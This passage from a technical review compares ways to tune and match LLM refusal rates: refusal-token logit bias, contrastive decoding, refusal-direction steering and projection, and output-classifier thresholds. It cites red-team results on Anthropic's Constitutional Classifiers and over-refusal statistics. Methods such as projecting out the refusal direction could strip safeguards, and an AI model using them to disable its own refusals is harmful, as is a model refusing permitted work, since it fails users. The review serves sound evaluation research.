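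The reply format also matters. On multiple-choice questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. By the odds formula, that instruction had about the same effect as a bias of −2.9. A bias chosen with one reply format may therefore give a very different refusal rate with another.

Researchers often use first-token probabilities as a refusal score, but they measure different words. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which tests models that accept images, calculates the log-odds of words such as "Sorry" and "I" against every other token. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusal words, including "I", with eight words typical of answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". The list of answer words leaves out "The", which opened 31% of Llama's non-refusals in the study by Epifantsev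 and colleagues.

A longer phrase is more specific but misses refusals with other wording. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the probability of "I can't" as a refusal score for Llama 3.2 3B. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the model's refusals. The area under the ROC curve was 0.764, so a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one about 76% of the time. The team reports very low probabilities even for refused prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase accounting for most refusals. Their calculation may therefore have made the phrase look less useful than it is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, scored a complete sentence, "I can't fulfill that request." This avoids confusion with ordinary answers but is even more tied to one wording.

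Using a list of refusal phrases helps some models much more than others. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the first-token probabilities of the words in ten common refusal phrases. They classified a request as harmful if its pattern of probabilities resembled those of known harmful requests. The benign requests were general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and everyday instructions.

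| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 93.9% | 45.8% |

The same 22 tokens represented the phrases in both Qwen models, so the vocabulary doesn't explain the gap between them. Qwen3's wording is more consistent, with a single refusal token the most likely of the 22 on 98.6% of harmful requests, compared with 61.3% in Qwen2. A bias on refusal words would therefore probably control refusals better in Qwen3 than in Qwen2, and a comparison at matched false-refusal rates could favour Qwen3 partly because of its uniform phrasing.

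Lee and colleagues raised accuracy from 71% to 97% for Qwen2 and from 76% to 92% for Mistral by adding 500 other tokens whose probabilities differed most between harmful and benign requests. But these tokens are only signs that a request is harmful, and making them more likely would not make the model refuse. The team instead built a filter that blocks a request when its score is too close to those of known harmful requests. Such a filter can only make a model stricter, and its errors also vary by model. Of 100 benign requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, it blocked 1 with Llama 3 8B and 28 with Mistral.

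An outsider may be able to calculate such scores even for a closed model if it returns some token probabilities. In a simulation on three open models, the filter made the same decision on 6,998 of 6,999 requests when it had only the 20 most likely first tokens.

A reply may run for several tokens before it is clear whether it is a refusal. "I" can begin either a refusal or an answer, so *Refusal-Gated Decoding* keeps generating until the text either departs from every known refusal opening or reaches its end. Some replies repeat the question before declining it. A bias on the first token does not directly affect whether a refusal appears later. Biasing the whole reply is worse, because a strong bias toward "cannot" would also distort ordinary answers. Where a provider lets outsiders set a logit bias, it normally applies to every token in the reply.

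### Deriving the refusal words from a system prompt

*Please refuse to answer me!* uses contrastive decoding with an extreme system prompt, which is the paper's title, instead of a fixed list of words. The method subtracts the normal logits from the logits under the extreme prompt to find which tokens the prompt makes more likely. It then converts the differences to probabilities to get a refusal distribution, which it recalculates for each request and each of the first few tokens.

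In one example, Qwen3 8B refused a harmless question about killing in a video game. It gave "I" a probability of 60.8% as the first token and "Sure" 0.41%. By the odds formula, "Sure" would need a bias of about 5 to become as likely as "I". The refusal distribution makes such adjustments without anyone having to choose the words.

An earlier method, SelfCD, subtracts a similar distribution on every request. The newer one, AdaCD, adds the distribution if the extreme prompt leaves the model's most likely token unchanged and the model is almost as confident in that token without the prompt. Otherwise it subtracts the distribution. The idea is that a model would refuse a truly malicious request in much the same way with or without the extreme prompt.

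The table shows average refusal rates across three sets of harmless requests and three sets of malicious ones.

| Model | Harmless: unmodified | SelfCD | AdaCD | Malicious: unmodified | SelfCD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% | 36.5% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 99.7% |

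SelfCD reduced refusals of both harmless and malicious requests, but it reduced refusals of malicious requests more than a pure change in the criterion would. With SelfCD, Llama refused 91.5% of malicious requests at a false-refusal rate of 19.9%. On an equal-variance curve through its unmodified rates, it would refuse about 98% at the same false-refusal rate. SelfCD did far better than overturning refusals at random, which would leave about 61%, but it still seems to have made the model worse at telling the requests apart. This calculation is rough because the averages combine several datasets.

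AdaCD refused fewer harmless requests while refusing about as many malicious ones. This makes it an attractive defence, but it is awkward as a refusal control because it improves the model's discriminability as well as moving its criterion. If an evaluator loosened one model with AdaCD and left another at its ordinary setting, the improved discriminability would give the first model an unfair advantage. Applying AdaCD to every model would be fairer.

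### How short openings change selectivity

A large enough bias forces the model to start with a particular token, so experiments with fixed openings show what happens at the extreme. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested several openings on Olmo-3-7B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to act as an assistant. They supplied the first few tokens of each reply, let the model write the rest and ran every XSTest prompt eight times. The last column of the table gives d' under the equal-variance formula.

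| Opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 1.0 |
| A full stop and blank line, then "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 2.6 |
| An apology | about 99% | about 89% | 1.3 |

The openings changed selectivity as well as the criterion, since one version of "Okay" raised selectivity and the other lowered it. After "Okay" and a blank line, the model tended to discuss the request before deciding what to do, and only 0.2% of its replies to unsafe prompts were harmful. After "Okay" and a space, it tended to start following the request at once, and 42.4% were harmful. With no opening supplied, 27.3% were harmful.

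The team attributes these effects to the training data, where "Okay" often opens a passage of reasoning. Two Qwen3 base models didn't show the same benefit, and "Okay" after a blank line made them refuse unsafe prompts less often. The same bias could therefore make one model more selective and another less so.

A finished chatbot may be less sensitive to its first words than a base model, but an evaluator who changes the probability of refusal tokens at the start of a response should still check whether this changes d'. In reasoning models, the first visible word may matter little because the chain of thought often determines whether the model refuses.

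### Direct tests of biasing refusal words

Little seems to have been published since 2025 on biasing ordinary refusal words directly. In *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries*, Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues (2025) got small reasoning models to give more substantive answers to sensitive prompts, but they did so by suppressing formatting tokens rather than refusal words.

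The closest result is an older one from Jain and colleagues, who trained five refusal tokens. Adding a bias of 4 to two of them raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.943, nearly as much as setting thresholds did. Those two tokens were for requests that treat the model as a person and questions with no definite answer, so the test did not involve safety refusals. On other tasks, biasing a single token can match the effect of steering a model's internal activations, which makes the lack of tests on refusal more surprising.

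An evaluator with an open-weight model could run such a test with little compute. For each prompt, the model would write one reply that starts with a full refusal phrase and another that starts with its most likely opening outside a list of refusal phrases. At each threshold, the evaluator would count the first reply if the refusal phrase's probability exceeded the threshold, and the second otherwise. If the points lie no higher than the random-refusal line, the phrase is not a usable control for that model.

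## Steering along a refusal direction

How well a bias on refusal words works depends on the list of words. Steering avoids the list by changing a model's internal activations before the model picks any words. An activation is the set of numbers, usually several thousand, that represents the text so far at one token and one layer of the network. If pushing the activations in some direction makes refusals more likely, the size of the push can be used to control how often the model refuses.

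Steering requires the model's weights, or at least software that can alter its activations while it runs, so outsiders can normally steer only open-weight models.

### The direction and the two formulas

The usual refusal direction is a difference of means. The evaluator runs some harmful and some harmless requests through the model, records the activation x for each at the same layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

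r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, changed the refusals of 13 open chat models with two operations on this direction. Addition moves every activation by the same amount:

x′ = x + αr

A positive α makes the model refuse more, and a negative α makes it refuse less. Projection instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

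x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and x · r̂ is the activation's component along it.

The two operations affect a ROC curve very differently. Suppose three requests have components of 1, 4 and 6 along the direction, and the model refuses any request above 5. Adding 2 changes the components to 3, 6 and 8, so the model now refuses the second request as well as the third. The order is unchanged, and the effect is the same as lowering the criterion from 5 to 3. Projection sets all three components to 0, so the model can no longer use them to tell the requests apart.

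If a model's refusals depend on a weighted sum of its activations, w · x, then adding αr to the activations changes that sum by α(w · r). This change is the same for every request, so it has the same effect as moving the refusal threshold. Projecting out r changes the sum by a different amount for each request. Addition is therefore the natural choice for matching false-refusal rates, and α is the setting to sweep.

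In real models, the layers after the point where the refusal direction is added are not linear, and the same addition may affect some requests more than others, so experiments have to test whether it moves only the criterion. These tests take more compute than a sweep of token probabilities because the model has to write new replies at every strength.

### Eleven directions with similar trade-offs

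The result might depend on which requests the evaluator uses to build the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this with eleven directions in each of three open models. Some come from harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others come from requests a model can't properly answer, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat it as a person, and one comes from XSTest.

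Refusal directions built from different kinds of request differ by more than sampling noise would explain. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two such directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions built from separate samples of the same kind of request had similarities of about 0.96 or more.

At the strengths used in the main results, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or benign. Refusal rates that high hide differences between directions, so the sweep at lower strengths is more informative. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma with five of the eleven directions.

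| Direction built from | Harmful, strength 10 | Benign, strength 10 | Harmful, strength 30 | Benign, strength 30 | Harmful, strength 60 | Benign, strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95% | 22% | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest | 96% | 24% | 95% | 65% | 100% | 96% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% | 24% | 95% | 38% | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 89% | 22% | 91% | 38% | 95% | 69% |
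| Incomplete requests | 94% | 20% | 92% | 38% | 94% | 47% |

The directions need different strengths to reach the same false-refusal rate, but at that rate they refuse similar shares of harmful prompts. The crime direction at strength 30 and the direction for treating the model as a person at strength 60 both give a false-refusal rate of 66%, and they refuse 98% and 100% of the harmful prompts, respectively. The XSTest direction refuses 95% at almost the same false-refusal rate. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so these results differ by only a few prompts.

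However, similar trade-offs can still be poor. Averaged over all eleven directions, raising the strength from 10 to 30 increased false refusals from 23% to 55% but correct refusals only from 94% to 96%. Refusing extra requests at random would have done equally well. Discriminability fell with every direction, from an average of about 2.3 to 1.7. Unequal variance probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because a straight line through the two average points would have a slope of about 0.24, far below the range that Cacioli found for factual answers.

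Two things limit what this result shows. At strength 10, Gemma already refused all but about six of the 100 harmful prompts, so stronger steering could add only about six more refusals. The team also filled half of the test set with prompts that the unsteered model was supposed to get wrong, so that it would refuse exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. Yet with a weak push toward refusal, Gemma refused only about 23% of the benign prompts, when it should have refused more than half. The labels used to pick the prompts may therefore not match how the model behaved in the sweep. The results are better for comparing directions with each other than for measuring how much steering changes the unsteered model's behavior.

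The choice of direction affected how the models worded their refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the incomplete-request direction replied that it couldn't understand the question. In Gemma, 76% of the replies with that direction treated a harmful request as unclear. When Gemma was steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all its replies cited the model's own limits. Most directions built from harmful requests produced refusals that cited safety. The link between direction and wording was weaker in Llama 3 8B.

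If a steered model replies "I don't understand," an evaluator might count the reply as a clarifying question instead of a refusal, which would affect the matching. A direction built from harmful requests is safer because the steered refusals are more likely to resemble the model's normal ones.

Such a direction may have little effect on refusals that have other causes. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training in two small models. Three ways of calculating the direction worked about equally well. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together did not reliably control those refusals. If a company's system prompt tells its assistant to decline certain topics, steering along a safety direction may not reduce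 those refusals enough to reach the matched rate.

### Steering the decision to use a tool

The most careful test of whether steering moves only the criterion concerns tool use rather than harm. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues published FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a certain tool would be wise in a given physical situation. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but unwise in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it brings the situation to normal.

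The rule allows the two properties to be measured separately. Sensitivity is how steeply a model's share of "yes" answers rises with the score. The criterion is the score at which the model answers "yes" half the time, so a model with a high criterion tends to act only when the score is high.

Dong and colleagues built a direction from the difference between a model's average activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no". They steered a copy of the model along this direction, then used distillation, which means they trained the original, unsteered model to match the steered copy's answer probabilities. The table shows the results on questions not used in the training.

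| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Criterion before | Criterion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | above 3 | 0.19 |

All four models became more likely to act, and none of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the data rule out a change of more than 0.12 in either direction. The data don't rule out a change that large for the other two models, and Mistral's sensitivity fell by more than a quarter.

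The distilled models were also more willing to act across six other benchmarks, which gave 23 usable combinations of model and benchmark. The area under the ROC curve, which measures discrimination independently of the criterion, could be calculated for five of these benchmarks. It stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model.

Part of this stability comes from how the team chose the steering strength. They accepted only strengths that kept sensitivity close to its unsteered value, then picked the one that moved the criterion furthest. Only one of the strengths they tried on Gemma qualified. When they doubled it, the model answered "yes" 81% of the time and its criterion left the measurable range. In a separate experiment with steering alone, Mistral had no acceptable strength on two of four benchmarks. An evaluator can't count on finding a stable strength that also gives the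 matched false-refusal rate.

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's answers, so random directions are a useful control. When the team distilled from a copy steered in a random direction of the same length, the criterion moved at most a fifth as far as it did with the refusal direction. This was a weak test, because the random direction changed the balance between "yes" and "no" much less than the refusal direction did. The team therefore tried two random directions per model, scaled up to disturb the answers as much as the refusal direction. Four of the eight left the criterion about where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. None moved the criterion toward acting while keeping sensitivity intact.

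Steering without distillation was less dependable. On When2Call, a benchmark about when to call a software tool, steering raised Mistral's call rate from 37% to 55%. Steering moved 11 of 16 models significantly in the intended direction. Only four of those also met three further criteria. Their shift grew steadily with steering strength, was at least three times as large as the shift from other directions, and kept at least half its size when the team removed the part of the direction that overlapped with refusal and two other traits.

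A much simpler control, a bias on the answer word, did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, as one would expect if steering merely moves a threshold. The team used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose both the bias and the steering's sign and strength.

Those benchmarks had a fixed answer word, though, and refusals usually don't. On two other benchmarks, which had no "yes" or "no" answer, a model distilled from a steered copy shifted further than one distilled from a copy biased toward "yes", for both of the models tested. Steering is therefore most likely to be worth the extra work when replies are free text, as refusals normally are. This extrapolates from tool use to refusal, and the directions for the two are largely separate.

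### Vectors that reduce false refusals specifically

Some methods try to remove false refusals while keeping correct ones. For *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues calculated a second vector, w, by comparing dangerous-looking but harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset with ordinary harmless ones. Removing w by projection made Llama 2 7B answer all the OR-Bench prompts, but also 46.1% of the harmful ones, because w overlapped with the general refusal direction. They therefore subtracted the overlap first:

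w′ = w − λ(w · r̂) r̂

With λ at 1, the new vector w′ is at a right angle to the refusal direction. Removing w′ raised the model's compliance on the OR-Bench prompts from 14.8% to 65.6%. Compliance on harmful prompts rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%, or from three to four of the 128 prompts.

The method did more than change the model's criterion, since the rates imply that d' rose from about 0.9 to 2.3. If the model had moved along its original equal-variance curve to the same false-refusal rate, it would have complied with about 29% of the harmful prompts.

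The first pair of harm figures comes from a search for refusal phrases. Measured with a trained classifier, harmful compliance was 1.6% before and 5.4% after. The curve still improved by that measure, but harmful compliance rose by about five prompts in 128 instead of one.

False refusals fell most on the kind of prompt the team had used to build the vector. Compliance rose from 13.6% to 42.4% on a hard subset of XSTest's safe prompts, and from 59% to 65% on OKTest, another collection of safe questions. An evaluator who builds a vector from the benchmark used for matching could therefore reach the target rate on that benchmark with a model that still refuses far more of other benign prompts. The prompts used to build the vector should come from a different source than those used for matching.

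A lower λ leaves more of the overlap, so removing the vector also weakens correct refusals. In one example, Llama 2 first refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, then warned that this could harm the fish's health, then gave the instructions. An evaluator could use λ to control refusal, but varying it would produce a different curve from simply steering along the refusal direction.

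Matching models with such a vector means comparing improved versions of them, so the evaluator would have to apply it to every model, as with AdaCD. The comparison still wouldn't be neutral, because some models gain much more than others. On the OR-Bench prompts, compliance rose by 51 points for Llama 2 7B but by only 13 points for Gemma 7B.

### Effects on other abilities

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect on general ability. They compared removing the vector with using Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt, which they applied to all five models. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

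| Model | ARC: unmodified | ARC: system prompt | ARC: vector removed | MMLU: unmodified | MMLU: system prompt | MMLU: vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 47.6 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.7 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 63.4 |

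The system prompt lowered four of the models' ARC scores by 5 to 9 points, while removing the vector lowered scores by at most about 1 point. Neither had much effect on MMLU. The comparison favours the vector somewhat, since the team had discarded any candidate vector that noticeably changed the model's first-word probabilities. The system prompt also generally made the models stricter, whereas removing the vector made them laxer.

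Steering a model to be stricter also hurt its performance on some tests. When the team added the general refusal direction to Llama 2 7B, harmful compliance fell, but the model also scored lower on ARC and MMLU and became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, went up, apparently because cautious replies score well on it. An evaluator who makes a model stricter by adding this direction should rerun a test of general ability at the matched setting, because a lower rate of harmful help might partly reflect a less capable model.

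### Whether an optimised vector beats a weaker push

More recently, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, started with an ordinary refusal vector and repeatedly adjusted it while keeping its length fixed. They aimed to make the model's later activations match those of a model steered toward refusal on harmful prompts, and those of the unsteered model on benign prompts.

The team tested benign prompts from FalseReject and harmful ones from HarmBench, about 320 of each. They counted partial answers separately, so the table has both full answers and direct refusals for the benign prompts.

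| Model | Vector | Benign: full answer | Benign: direct refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 56.3% | 4.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 38.4% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Optimised | 61.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.7% | 43.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 39.0% | 48.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Optimised | 41.0% | 45.9% | 20.3% |

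The ordinary vector controlled Qwen's refusals well if only direct refusals count. It more than halved harmful compliance, while random refusal at the same false-refusal rate would have reduced it only to about 30%. Discriminability stayed at roughly 2.1 to 2.3.

Compared with no steering, the optimised vector led Qwen to fully answer more benign prompts and comply with fewer harmful ones. That would be a better curve, but both gains are about five points and could be sampling error. The case is weaker still if only direct refusals count, because the optimised vector produced slightly more of them than no steering did.

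For Llama, the optimised vector has no visible advantage over applying the ordinary vector to only a random half of the requests. With the ordinary vector applied this way, the model would fully answer 41.4% of the benign prompts, directly refuse 45.8%, and comply with 20.3% of the harmful ones, which is almost identical to the results for the optimised vector.

Aravindan and colleagues correctly describe the results for both models as a reduction in false refusal compared with ordinary steering. But weaker ordinary steering would also reduce false refusal. To show that a new vector improves the curve, its developers need to compare it with the ordinary vector at the same false-refusal rate.

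### Steering models that reason first

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers can counteract steering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Steering had much less effect when they kept the chain of thought from the unsteered model than when the model wrote a new one under steering. The original chain of thought seems to have partly restored the original decision.

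The model therefore has to generate a new chain of thought at each steering strength, even though reusing one would save computing time. The evaluator also has to keep the rule for when steering applies the same throughout the sweep. The experiment used only harmful prompts and one model, so it doesn't show whether steering changed discriminability.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, steered Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, along a direction that separated harmful requests from benign ones. They steered it at every step of the reply and tested it on harmful and benign prompts that the unsteered model had answered, written in five Indian languages. The steered model refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the benign ones. Steering along a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

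A change in criterion can produce a ratio similar to 16 to 1 if the model starts on a steep part of its curve, so the ratio alone doesn't show that steering made the model better at recognising harm. If the model originally refused 90% of harmful requests and 2% of benign ones, the extra refusals would raise d' only from 3.34 to 3.37. If it originally refused 50% of harmful requests and the same 2% of benign ones, d' would rise from 2.05 to 2.50. The original refusal rates are needed to tell these cases apart.

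Kompella and Mahajan also tried a direction calculated from the difference between refusals and answers. It separated the two groups well, but steering with it produced at most one refusal in five attempts. A direction can distinguish refusals from answers without being able to cause refusals reliably, so researchers need to test the effect of steering directly.

### Incoherent replies at high strength

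Steering a model strongly enough makes it repeat itself or write nonsense. Kompella and Mahajan tried to increase refusals in Sarvam by amplifying one of the late components that contribute to them. Tripling that component's output made the model about 24 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and produced no refusals.

Automatic scoring can hide this problem. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered several open models along individual features, directions that a separate network had extracted from the activations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", then compared this scorer with an independent judge on 160 replies, half of them refusals, at eight steering strengths. The two agreed on 78% of the replies overall, but on only 60% at the second-highest strength and 50% at the highest,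 which is no better than guessing.

Repetitive nonsense contains no refusal phrases, so the scorer counted it as a non-refusal. The scorer also missed many refusals in less standard wording, finding only 46 of the 80 in the sample. The samples at each strength were small, probably about 20 replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But phrase matching also did badly on a reasoning model. Yang and colleagues found that it caught only 36% of refusals, while a trained safety classifier caught 84%.

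In a matched comparison, this kind of scoring error could make a model that no longer gives useful replies score well on both benign and harmful prompts. Nonsense in reply to a benign prompt would not count as a false refusal, so the measured false-refusal rate would stop rising and might fall. The evaluator might then increase the steering strength to reach the target rate. Nonsense in reply to a harmful prompt gives no harmful help, so the harmful compliance rate would fall.

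The evaluator should therefore put broken replies in a separate category and report how often they occur on both sets of prompts. Khan and colleagues flagged replies that were very short, repeated one token many times in a row, or had extremely low probability under the unsteered model. At one layer, these rules removed about 24% of the results. Removing such replies is reasonable when studying how steering works, but in a matched comparison it would leave out benign requests that got no useful answer.

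The sweep should stop at the strength where broken replies become more than occasional. If the model hasn't reached the matched rate by then, it can't reach that rate by steering along that direction, and the evaluator needs another control or a different target.

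## Changing the threshold of an output classifier

An output classifier scores how harmful each exchange (the user's request and the model's reply) appears, and blocks the reply if the score is above a threshold. The classifier may be a separate language model or a small probe that reads the main model's activations. Changing the threshold doesn't change what the main model writes, so a stricter setting can't make its replies incoherent, as strong steering can. A separate language model needs only the text of the exchange, so an evaluator can also use one to filter a closed model's replies.

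### From scores to a sweep

Some classifiers score a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Anthropic. After every token, its output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. The highest score a reply reaches therefore determines whether the system blocks it.

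One run is enough to sweep the threshold, as with refusal-token probabilities. The evaluator runs the model without the filter, saves the replies and records the highest score the classifier gives each one. If model B from the earlier example answers 980 of 1,000 benign requests, blocking the 80 highest-scoring answers raises its false-refusal rate from 2% to 10%. Each additional blocked answer changes the rate by 0.1 percentage points, a much finer step than most system prompts allow. The sweep is repeatable because the same classifier normally gives the same text the same score.

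A user may see something harmful before the system stops a reply. In the test of Anthropic's system, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one attack look like a complete success. The evaluator should therefore judge the part of a stopped reply that a user would have seen.

Some systems have one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Many pairs of thresholds then give the same false-refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues tried different combinations of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false refusals. A matched comparison needs a similar rule, and the harmful prompts used to choose the pair should be left out of the final test.

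### The combined rates

Let F be the model's own false-refusal rate and C its own harmful compliance rate. Let g be the share of the model's benign answers that the filter blocks, and h the share of its harmful answers that the filter blocks. The model refuses a share F of benign requests and answers the remaining 1 − F, of which the filter blocks a share g. On harmful requests, only the harmful answers that the filter lets through still count. The rates for the whole system are:

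false refusal = F + (1 − F)g

harmful compliance = C(1 − h)

Sharma and colleagues report figures that fit the first formula. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations with real users, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The combined rate was therefore 7.0%, and g was 3.4/96.4, or about 3.5%.

The formulas assume that a block counts as a refusal, which is not true of products that pass blocked requests to another model. They also require g and h to be measured on the model's own answers, because a classifier's published detection rate can be misleading. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful requests. Model B refuses 88 and gives harmful help with the other 12. If the ten requests that the classifier misses are all among those 12, it blocks only two of B's 12 harmful answers. Then h is 17%, not 90%, and harmful compliance falls only from 12% to 10%.

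A filter can only add to the model's own refusals, so the combined false-refusal rate is never below F. The matched rate can't be lower than the highest false-refusal rate among the unfiltered models. For models A and B, that minimum is 10%. To compare them at 2%, the evaluator would first have to make A refuse less by another means, such as a system prompt. If the provider has its own filter that the evaluator can't adjust, the minimum includes that filter's blocks too.

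### Model B at a false-refusal rate of 10%

Model A can stay as it is at a target of 10%, where it complies with 5% of harmful requests. Model B needs a filter with:

g = (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 8.2%

B would then tie with A if the filter blocked 58.3% of B's harmful answers, since 12% × (1 − 0.583) is about 5%. Whether it does depends on how well it separates B's harmful answers from B's benign ones. The table uses the equal-variance formula for the filter's scores.

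| Filter's d' on B's answers | Harmful answers blocked (h) | B's harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random blocking) | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 35% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 73% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.6% |

B has a higher harmful-compliance rate than A with the second filter in the table and a lower one with the third, although B itself is unchanged. On B's own equal-variance curve, harmful compliance at this false-refusal rate would be 2.6%, so the best filter makes B look considerably better than its own ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would.

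The comparison is also uneven at a target of 10%, because only B has a filter. At 15%, both models need one. If the filter has a d' of 2 on each model's answers, A's harmful compliance falls to 1.7% and B's to 2.3%. This puts A ahead, although B was ahead at 10% with the same filter. A improves sharply because the first few blocks are the most useful, and blocking 5.6% of its benign answers also blocks 66% of its harmful ones.

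The shared filter also narrows the gap between the two systems' harmful compliance rates, from seven points without it to about half a point at a 15% false-refusal rate. Much of the matched result therefore reflects the filter. An evaluator who wants to learn about the models should also report each one's unfiltered rates. Choosing a target high enough for the filter to act on every model helps too, although few users would accept a system that refuses 15% of their legitimate requests.

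### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It then invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by these classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a successful attack. The task was to get detailed answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part.

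In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, no single method that participants submitted produced answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Even after combining several methods, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The classifiers clearly did better than random refusal, which at that rate would have let most attacks through. But few people would use a chatbot that strict, and the red-teaming result does not show how much protection would remain at a tolerable false-refusal rate.

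Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts. A version of Claude with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%, the ordinary safety-trained version to 14%, and the safety-trained version with both classifiers to 0.5%. The classifiers blocked about 96% of the ordinary version's harmful answers. If they blocked the same share for the version without safety training, its rate would fall to about 0.6%, and the two versions would be almost impossible to tell apart by their harm rates.

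The team then built a less strict system that covered only chemical weapons. They limited the increase in the false-refusal rate to 0.5 percentage points on real multi-turn chatbot conversations from WildChat and to 5 points on OR-Bench. The classifiers cut the success rate of attack types absent from their training data from 86% to under 5%. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the rise in false refusals could be smaller.

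The classifiers made far more errors on advanced chemistry, wrongly flagging 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU. None of the limits used to choose the thresholds applied specifically to advanced chemistry. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of the subject, and larger classifiers did generally make fewer of them at the same level of protection. If an evaluator used this filter to match two models' false-refusal rates on everyday requests, their rates on technical requests could still differ widely, especially if one model gives chemists more detailed answers.

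### The two-stage successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute. First, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and response together. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

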